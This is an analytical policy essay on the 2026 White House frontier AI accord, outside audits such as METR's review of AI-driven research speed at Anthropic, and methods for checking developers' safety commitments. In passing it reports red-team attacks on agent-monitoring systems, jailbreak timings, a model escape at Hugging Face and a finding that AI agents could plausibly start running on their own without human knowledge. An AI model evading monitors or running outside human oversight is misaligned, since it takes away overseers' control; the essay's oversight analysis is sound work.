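On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which includes xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not. The accord has four points, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

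- Each company adopts internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into technical systems.
- People inside the company oversee the models and have enough power to act.
- Independent outsiders assess the company.
- An independent committee of the board reviews reports on how the controls are working.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. He also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", even though the agreement relies on outsiders doing so. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack, Duball notes. That is a good reason to want outside reviewers, since an internal team can't do much if executives overrule it and nobody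 else finds out.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to:

| What each company agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
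| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check, but their order causes problems. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its standards need to exist, so the auditor may start with nothing to audit against. The board committee could meet on the day the standards take effect, when there would be almost no compliance to review. And because the companies only "aim" to hold that meeting, a company could miss it and still claim to have complied.

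There is still no penalty for missing a deadline and no date by which an auditor must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and receive the report in 2028 without missing any auditing deadline. The White House also hasn't fully defined what companies must monitor. Its statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to the alignment of models "around critical areas" and to models that access systems "in unexpected ways". One auditor could read this as covering only escapes like the one that hit Hugging Face, while another could include anything dangerous a model might do.

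By 6 December none of the deadlines had passed. Anthropic had already named several evaluators, but it is unclear whether they count. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described the September pledge as one to work with "auditors or evaluators", whereas the December statement requires companies to hire an auditor. METR, Anthropic's best-known evaluator, takes no fee from the company and doesn't audit it against a standard.

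### What an audit has to settle

Before an audit starts, someone has to decide what it covers, what standard to use, what the auditor can see, what ties the auditor may have to the company, who pays and what the public learns. Under the deadlines, companies decide nearly all of this themselves. METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, is one example of how these decisions can be made.

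| Decision | The accord's deadlines | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Model safety", without a full definition | One question about the speed of research |
| Standard | Each company's own, due a month after the auditor | None; METR compared recent progress with earlier progress |
| Access | Not specified | Internal data and about 15 interviews; Anthropic could refuse requests |
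| Independence | The auditor must be external | METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions |
| Payment | The company hires the auditor | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Publication | No deadline for a public report | Published, with Anthropic's redactions |

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic show that access makes a large difference to what a reviewer can find. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February Risk Report that called the risk from automated research very low, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

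METR could find those faults by reading closely, but facts that a company has left out are much harder to find. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that the February report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, but readers learned this only because the reviewers disclosed it.

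Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get access much like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says the company gave six of them work computers and office space and cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. METR had almost finished its assessment of research speed when Anthropic made the announcement.

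### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the METR staff did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

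Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The last column below converts each estimate into months of progress at the old pace.

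| Analysis | Pace compared with before | Progress made in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times | 23 months' worth |
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 times | 13 months' worth |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 times | 35 months' worth |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times | 17 months' worth |

The main estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The alternatives make different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and most of them fit the data about equally well. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

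*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's faster pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. A doubling adds 100% to the old pace. If the causes simply add up, AI contributed 80 percentage points of that increase, and without it Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old speed.

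This 80% is a judgement and much less certain than the finding on compute. One researcher told METR that AI had led staff to try ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff's average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the results, and the experiment may fail.

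### The August report and the threshold

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident in the private version. There it put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but Brinsa reports that it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

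The small difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at twice the earlier pace. A reader of the public report would have thought the company was safely below the threshold, while the company itself considered it plausible that it was not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but they differed over how close the company was to its threshold.

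METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR instead used a fixed period that included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, which may make the later increase look larger. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

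Anthropic had told investors that week that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told them it had met the threshold. The timing is weak evidence that the review had some influence. The company had seen the findings before publication, because it had to redact them, and its lawyers had their own reasons to keep a share prospectus accurate. It might have made the same statement without METR, perhaps a little later.

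METR's account of the private August wording is stronger evidence of what outside review can add, because no benchmark on public models would have revealed that Anthropic's private report was less confident than its public one. METR could also include unreleased models in the timeline, dating them by when most employees got access. People who follow only public releases miss the months when a model may already be helping to build its successor.

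### What readers could not check

Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

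Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might have reached a different estimate. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The 80% figure is the hardest to check because it depends on how METR weighed competing explanations, and readers can't see all the evidence.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, gave the same reason, added that the details were commercially sensitive, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it. The reasoning is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the danger the review was about. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same explanation,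 and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind the redactions.

A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgement without making anything public. So could CAISI, which already handles secret information about models. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted evidence after a year or so, when it would be less useful to rivals. None of these steps would help if the company's records were incomplete. METR interviewed staff as well as reading documents, which gave it some protection, but testing the unreleased models would have given it more. METR had such access in an earlier study, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), in which it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without human knowledge.

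### Who chooses the auditor

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, so it can choose a lenient one. An auditor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. METR's reviews show that an invited reviewer can still be blunt, but Anthropic was free to stop inviting METR.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR meets this test fairly well. It took no fee for the assessment, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it depends on developers for access, and an evaluator without access has little to report. The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is in a more difficult position because it has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, so a harsh report could put other business at risk.

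A government body could reduce the problem by approving a list of auditors and assigning them to companies. It would be simpler to make each company publish its agreement with the auditor and give a reason if it ends the agreement early.

### Standards and staff

Auditors under the accord will apparently have to check each company against standards it wrote itself, whereas financial auditors use accounting rules that the company did not write. A company with weak standards could pass easily while a rival with more ambitious ones failed, so the results would be little help in judging which company was safer.

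Microsoft wants governments to agree on common evidence standards and evaluator qualifications. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, also calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Common standards would make audits comparable, but they take time to write, and the six companies have only four weeks to hire their auditors.

There may not be enough qualified people either. METR's assessment took about 27.5 person-weeks (2.5 × 11) to answer one question about one company. Answering the same question for all six companies would take about 165 person-weeks, and a full audit would have to cover many more questions. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to do this work are employed by the developers or own shares in them. Illinois's law will add to the demand when its audit duty begins.

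Each new auditor is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the developer's computers reduces this risk, but it may let the developer see what they are looking for.

Narrow audits need far fewer people. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities. These tests give a company specific faults to fix, and the tester can return to check whether it has fixed them. They also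 suit the accord, which is largely about monitoring models for unexpected behaviour. An auditor starting at the beginning of January could finish before the board committees are due to meet on the 31st.

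## Checking whether developers keep their commitments

Few outsiders will get the access that METR had at Anthropic. Journalists, researchers and most officials have to compare what a developer promised with what it has published, and several research groups have scored developers this way.

### How to score a promise

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies kept the 2023 White House commitments, which 16 companies had signed by July 2024. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For example, the promise to protect unreleased model weights became three indicators, covering cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

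They then searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, each noting a source and a quotation, and the whole team discussed the cases where the two disagreed. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points (83%) and Apple earned four (13%). The average score was 53%.

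Before discussion, the two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Two people who each awarded points at random in 53% of cases would agree about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50), so the researchers got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, partly because the commitments are so vague. They differed on about seven of a typical company's 30 indicators, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, which earned 24 points, means very little. Its lead over Apple, however, is too large to be an accident of scoring.

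Some points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they make no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

A company's own account is a good place to find its promises. Anthropic keeps a page that sorts its practices by subject and names the voluntary commitments that each one relates to, such as those made in Seoul. The page is much weaker evidence that the company keeps its promises, because outsiders can check some of its claims far more easily than others:

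| Anthropic's claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months | Compare the publication dates |
| UK AISI and CAISI have tested its models | Look for the two bodies' own reports, or ask them |
| Access to its models requires two-party controls and multifactor authentication | Only someone with inside access can check |

### When a company says nothing

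Suppose a researcher checks a company against 30 indicators and finds that it has met 12 and failed 6. For the other 12, there is no public evidence either way.

| Treatment of the 12 unknown indicators | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 12 ÷ 30 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 12 ÷ 18 | 67% |
| Count them as met | 24 ÷ 30 | 80% |

The company's true score is between 40% and 80%. The 67% is a good estimate only if the company does as well on what it keeps private as on what it discloses, which is unlikely if it prefers to publish good news.

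Leaving out the unknown indicators also gives companies a reason to hide failures. If this company removed the evidence of three of its six failures, its score would rise from 67% to 80% (12 ÷ 15) without any change in its conduct. Wang and colleagues counted unknown indicators as failures, which avoids this problem. But only one of the eight White House commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep most of its promises in private and still score badly.

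The problem is clearest for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies got no points. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights but keep its precautions secret to avoid helping thieves, and some of the companies barely develop models of their own. The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The higher figure cannot be right. Only five companies scored, and none earned more than two of the three points, so the average could not exceed 21% (5 × 66.7 ÷ 16).

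A researcher should therefore publish the three counts (12 met, 6 failed, 12 unknown) alongside any percentage. Readers can then see whether a low score reflects bad conduct or missing information.

### What the other scores measure

Three other projects measure something other than whether companies keep their commitments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores how much companies disclose about their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores how much companies promise in their safety frameworks, judged against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts grade companies' overall safety practices.

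| Scored by | Subject | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of kept promises | 16 companies, 30 indicators | 13% to 83%; average 53% |
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure | 13 companies, 100 indicators | 14 to 95 points; average 40.7 |
| Stelling and colleagues | Content of safety frameworks | 12 companies, 65 criteria | 8% to 34%; median 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices overall | 9 companies, 37 indicators | F to C+; Anthropic highest |

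OpenAI came first for keeping its White House promises, but second to last for disclosure among the six companies that the transparency index has covered in every edition. Both results can be right, because a company can take many of the steps it promised and still keep its training data secret.

The transparency index gives companies the most opportunity to respond. Its researchers ask each company for a report on its own practices and discuss the scores with those that take part. In the 2024 edition, this led companies to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But companies that put more effort into the process score higher, whatever their conduct.

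The average score in that index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies, including the low-scoring xAI. Specific facts that companies stopped disclosing are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

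Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could therefore score well for having a danger threshold even if it's too high to catch a dangerous model. The study also covers Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 change. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published the reasoning behind every score. The study's most useful finding is that a company that copied the best provision on each subject from its rivals would score 54%, three times the median, so companies can't blame weak frameworks on a lack of better examples.

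The Future of Life Institute's grades depend most on opinion. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. One indicator measures cooperation with the institute by checking whether a company answered its survey. Another measures policy views by checking whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it failed to return the survey, so some of its drop may reflect missing information rather than worse conduct.

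The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. Its reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development. This criticism is better supported than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new wording. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative.

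### Late and missing safety reports

Promises to publish a document are easy to check. The Seoul deadline for safety frameworks passed in February 2025, and Stelling and colleagues later found that six signatories had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

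Reports on individual models cause more arguments. When developers release a model, they usually publish a model card or system card describing its abilities, risks and test results. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics said this broke promises Google had made to the Biden White House and at an international summit.

Google later published a six-page card, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called "meager". According to a second report in Fortune, Google called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate" and said that a fuller technical report would follow when the final version of the model was available to everyone. This explanation is weak because people could already use the model, so any danger had already begun. Developers who promise to publish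 a report "at release" should therefore specify whether a preview counts.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. The company said it had run its own evaluations (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Even if that was true, running them did not meet the commitment, because xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

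Outsiders can make mistakes too. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) wrote that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks and that OpenAI had apparently released it without safety tests. Readers replied that Pro was probably the same model with extra software that makes several attempts at a problem and picks the best. OpenAI had considered tests of the underlying model sufficient for an earlier Pro version. Mahajan and the co-author added a prominent correction and admitted that they should have looked into this first.

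They still had a point, because outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's reasons for testing GPT-5 Pro also applied to GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had written in GPT-5's system card that running several attempts can raise a model's scores, and that it had tested the Pro version's biological abilities because the ordinary version was close to a danger threshold. It could have settled the matter with one sentence in the newer card about whether it had tested GPT-5.4 Pro and, if not, why not.

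A company can also publish a report on time but leave out information it promised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes a complaint by the Midas Project that OpenAI's system cards lack the risk ratings promised in its compliance framework. OpenAI says it is confident it complied. A full report may still be misleading. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, argues that the card overstates how much of its content outsiders can verify.

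### Tracking changes to frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. xAI's draft framework contained specific danger thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI released the model in July 2025 and published its final framework the next month without those thresholds. Someone who read only the final version would not know they had existed.

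Outsiders therefore need dated copies. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected 43 versions of 12 developers' frameworks, some from the Internet Archive. Zhu also recorded a hash of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if any character does. Comparing hashes can reveal when a company has replaced a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, two of which changed a commitment in substance.

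The next step is to match each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one. An edit matters if it changes what the commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how firm the duty is, what the public learns or what happens as a result. The first three examples below come from Zhu's study and the last two are invented.

| Edit | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind replaces "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with "from historical rates" in its threshold for AI-accelerated research | Weaker | The threshold loses its number and its baseline |
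| OpenAI replaces a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with an optional clause on third-party evaluation | Weaker | The company may now choose not to do it |
| Anthropic moves its commitments on security audits from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework | Depends on the new text | The promise may be easier to enforce there, but harder to find |
| "We may publish the results" becomes "We will publish the results" | Stronger | An option becomes a duty |
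| The safety committee gets a new name and keeps its powers | Neutral | Nobody's duties change |

Google DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu found 392 material changes across the eight revisions for which companies published some account of the changes. The companies clearly announced 36% of them, mentioned only the general subject of another 34%, and did not mention the other 30%. They did not clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

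Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to 48% (230 of 479) when 173 new commitments are included. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because every change counts equally, whether it affects a minor reporting duty or a promise to stop training.

Another limitation of the study is how the changes were coded. A Claude model did most of the first round, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and other Claude models checked the results. No second person coded the changes independently, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the 12 developers studied. The models' coding also often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the individual examples, which readers can check because Zhu published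 the texts.

The law gives outsiders only some help in tracking changes to commitments. California requires developers to give a reason for a material change, and the EU's code of practice requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company could arguably satisfy both with a general statement that it had made its safeguards "more flexible". Zhu wants companies to list every changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy of the old text would partly meet this request with almost no extra work. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions but did not for its largest, in February 2026.

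### Checking one commitment

A journalist or official can use the same methods to check a single promise in a few days. The accord between the White House and six developers is a good test case because each company has agreed to engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026.

1. Save the exact wording, with its date and source, and check that no later version has replaced it.
2. Turn the promise into yes-or-no questions and decide what will count as evidence before looking for any. Has the company signed a contract with an auditor? Did it sign by 31 December? Is the auditor a separate organisation? A letter of intent would not count as a contract.
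3. Look for evidence from someone other than the company. The auditor could confirm the contract and its date. A statement in a stock market filing is stronger than one in a blog post, because investors can sue over a false one.
4. Ask a second person to answer the questions from the same evidence, without seeing the first person's answers. If the answers differ, check whether the promise is ambiguous and, if it is, say so in the published result.
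5. Send the company the findings and give it a week to reply. Ask for a document, not just an assurance.
6. Publish the evidence, the company's reply and one of four verdicts: kept, kept late, broken or no public evidence. If a company signs its contract on 5 January, it has kept the promise late. If it says that it has hired an auditor but won't name the firm or show the contract, the verdict is "no public evidence".

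## Measuring what the rules change

A company may already have planned to do what it promised, so a record of compliance cannot show whether a rule made a difference.

Official announcements are even less informative, because they mostly count activity, such as models tested or letters sent. These counts would be the same if developers changed nothing in response.

The effect of a rule on a company is:

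effect = what happened with the rule − what would have happened without it

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so researchers always have to estimate it from other evidence, such as the company's past conduct or the conduct of companies the rule doesn't cover.

### Before and after

The simplest design compares the same developers before and after a rule takes effect. It works well when little else is changing, which is rarely true of frontier AI.

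Figures in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* show how misleading this design could be. UK AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The earlier system took 10 minutes and the later one more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. If a safety law had taken effect between the two releases, a before-and-after study would have attributed the whole improvement to it. No American state law on frontier AI was in force yet, and UK AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of safeguards that several companies had added.

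The error can also go the other way. Ziosi and colleagues expect serious incidents to become more frequent as models improve. Comparing incident counts from before and after SB 53 would therefore probably make the law look harmful, even if it prevented some incidents.

A longer record helps show whether a rule had an effect, because a sudden change when the rule takes effect is harder to attribute to other causes than a rise that began years earlier. But companies often prepare for a rule before it binds them, which makes the change less sudden.

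### Covered and uncovered developers

Researchers can allow for changes that affect the whole industry by comparing developers that a rule covers with developers that it doesn't. The method is called difference-in-differences. In this invented example, the outcome is the average delay between finishing a model and releasing it:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 20 days | 45 days | +25 days |
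| Other developers | 18 days | 25 days | +7 days |
| Estimated effect | | | 18 days |

The developers not covered by the rule also took 7 days longer than before. Assuming the covered developers' delay would have grown by the same amount without the rule, it would have risen from 20 days to 27. It rose to 45, so the rule's estimated effect is 18 days. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 25 days.

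The estimate assumes that, without the rule, both groups' delays would have changed by the same amount, and earlier data can test this. Suppose that in the period before the rule, the covered developers' delay rose by 8 days and the others' by 2. The covered group's delay was then rising 6 days per period faster for some other reason, and if that trend would have continued, the estimate falls from 18 days to 12. This is a real risk with frontier AI laws because they apply to the largest developers, whose models are also the most attractive to attackers and the most closely watched by journalists.

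Rules can also influence developers they don't cover. If the other developers added 4 of their 7 extra days because they copied covered developers, only 3 of those days would have happened without the rules, and the true effect on covered developers is 22 days (25 − 3).

Even a correct estimate doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile. An 18-day delay is useful if engineers spend it fixing a dangerous fault, but wasteful if the model is finished and the developer is only waiting for an official to reply.

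### Staggered start dates

When several states adopt similar laws at different times, researchers can often use the later adopters as a comparison group. California's SB 53 takes effect a year before the New York and Illinois laws, so 2026 looks like a natural experiment.

Comparing states is a poor way to measure the effects of these laws. A study of factory safety could compare factories in California and New York, but a frontier developer usually releases the same model in every state at once, so California's law may have made a model safer for New Yorkers too. The largest developers will also fall under all three laws.

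Researchers can compare the duties. If in 2027 companies start sending California their incident reports within 72 hours, New York's shorter deadline is the likely cause. If they hire outside auditors, Illinois's audit duty is a possible cause, although the White House accord also requires an auditor.

A federal law could end these comparisons. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for "reverse federalism", under which Congress would adopt the main provisions of the state laws and then pre-empt the states. Uniform rules may be easier to follow, but without differences between states, researchers would find it harder to learn which duties work.

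### The small number of companies

Suppose the averages in the example come from six developers, three of them covered:

| Developer | Covered? | Change in delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | +31 days |
| B | Yes | +25 days |
| C | Yes | +19 days |
| D | No | +12 days |
| E | No | +6 days |
| F | No | +3 days |

A permutation test asks how easily chance could produce such a gap. If the rule had no effect, the "covered" labels mean nothing, and any three of the six developers could have had them. There are 20 ways to choose three from six:

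6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

The researcher calculates the gap between the two groups for all 20 groupings. The actual grouping gives the largest gap, 18 days. The one-sided p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the rule did nothing, is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%.

The p-value cannot fall below 5%, and would still be 5% if the three covered developers had each delayed their models by a year. It could easily be higher. If C's delay had risen by only 11 days, moving the label from C to D would give a larger gap than the real one, and the p-value would be 2 in 20, or 10%.

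| Developers | Covered | Possible groupings | Lowest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 5% |
| 8 | 6 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 0.4% |

The row with eight developers matches the September accord if Microsoft and Amazon are the comparison group for the six companies that signed. Even a perfect result there would be questionable, because the test assumes that any six of the eight were equally likely to have signed, and Microsoft and Amazon had their own reasons not to.

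Counting every model as a separate case adds little evidence, because one management decision can delay all of a company's models. Ten releases by three companies are much closer to three observations than to ten. Researchers therefore also need evidence of how a rule affected decisions, such as a launch plan that executives changed the day after an order arrived.

### What June 2026 suggests about deterrence

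The June export controls covered one company, so they could affect the rest of the industry only through deterrence. The Center for American Progress sees OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the order, as a sign of that deterrence.

There is good evidence that the government's request delayed the release. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had planned an open launch, which is unusually direct testimony about what would have happened without the request, though a chief executive has some reason to blame the government for a late product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes the models as broadly available, which puts the delay at about 13 days.

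It is much harder to show that OpenAI agreed because it feared an order like Anthropic's. Other explanations also fit:

- **The executive order of 2 June.** Both Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, and McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, connect the limited preview to this order and its voluntary reviews. The White House might have made the same request, and received the same answer, without the export controls.
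- **Unfinished testing.** Four private firms began attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month, so they had not finished when the preview began. The delay gave OpenAI more time to fix what they found. Altman's statement counts against this as the main reason, but it may have made the request easier to accept.
- **Business with the government.** OpenAI had a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems, and a company may do a large customer a favour without fearing punishment.

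OpenAI's agreement is only weak evidence that the export controls frightened it. Suppose a researcher initially sees a 50% chance that they did. Suppose also that a frightened company would agree to such a request 95% of the time, and an unafraid one 70% of the time. OpenAI's agreement then raises the probability to only 58% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70)). These percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever a company had several good reasons to agree.

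Deterrence probably explains some of the caution that developers showed that summer, since OpenAI had just seen its closest rival lose its two newest models overnight. But the order cannot explain all of it. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Outside firms were already testing GPT-5.6's defences nine days before the order.

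OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August is also weak evidence of deterrence, because its own safety framework required it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls it perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

Congress could get better evidence by asking OpenAI for its launch plans from before and after 12 June, and asking the White House when it first requested a limited preview. If OpenAI had already agreed to the limited preview by 11 June, the export controls cannot have been the reason.

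### Measuring the strength of safeguards

The time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak is probably the most useful indicator. UK AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097, or about 10% of the variation). Safeguards seem to depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them, and a rule can change that effort.

The 40-fold increase is still weak evidence of a trend. It comes from two models, which UK AISI does not name, and covers only requests for biological misuse, one of the best-defended fields. UK AISI found large differences between developers and between kinds of misuse, so if the two models came from different companies, that may explain part of the increase. UK AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

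OpenAI reports that UK AISI often needed only hours to develop universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 that worked on cyberattacks. For these tests, UK AISI could read the exact wording of the safeguard policy and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt, which ordinary attackers cannot do. This newer result isn't comparable to the earlier seven hours, which involved a different kind of misuse and a different level of access, so it doesn't show that safeguards have weakened.

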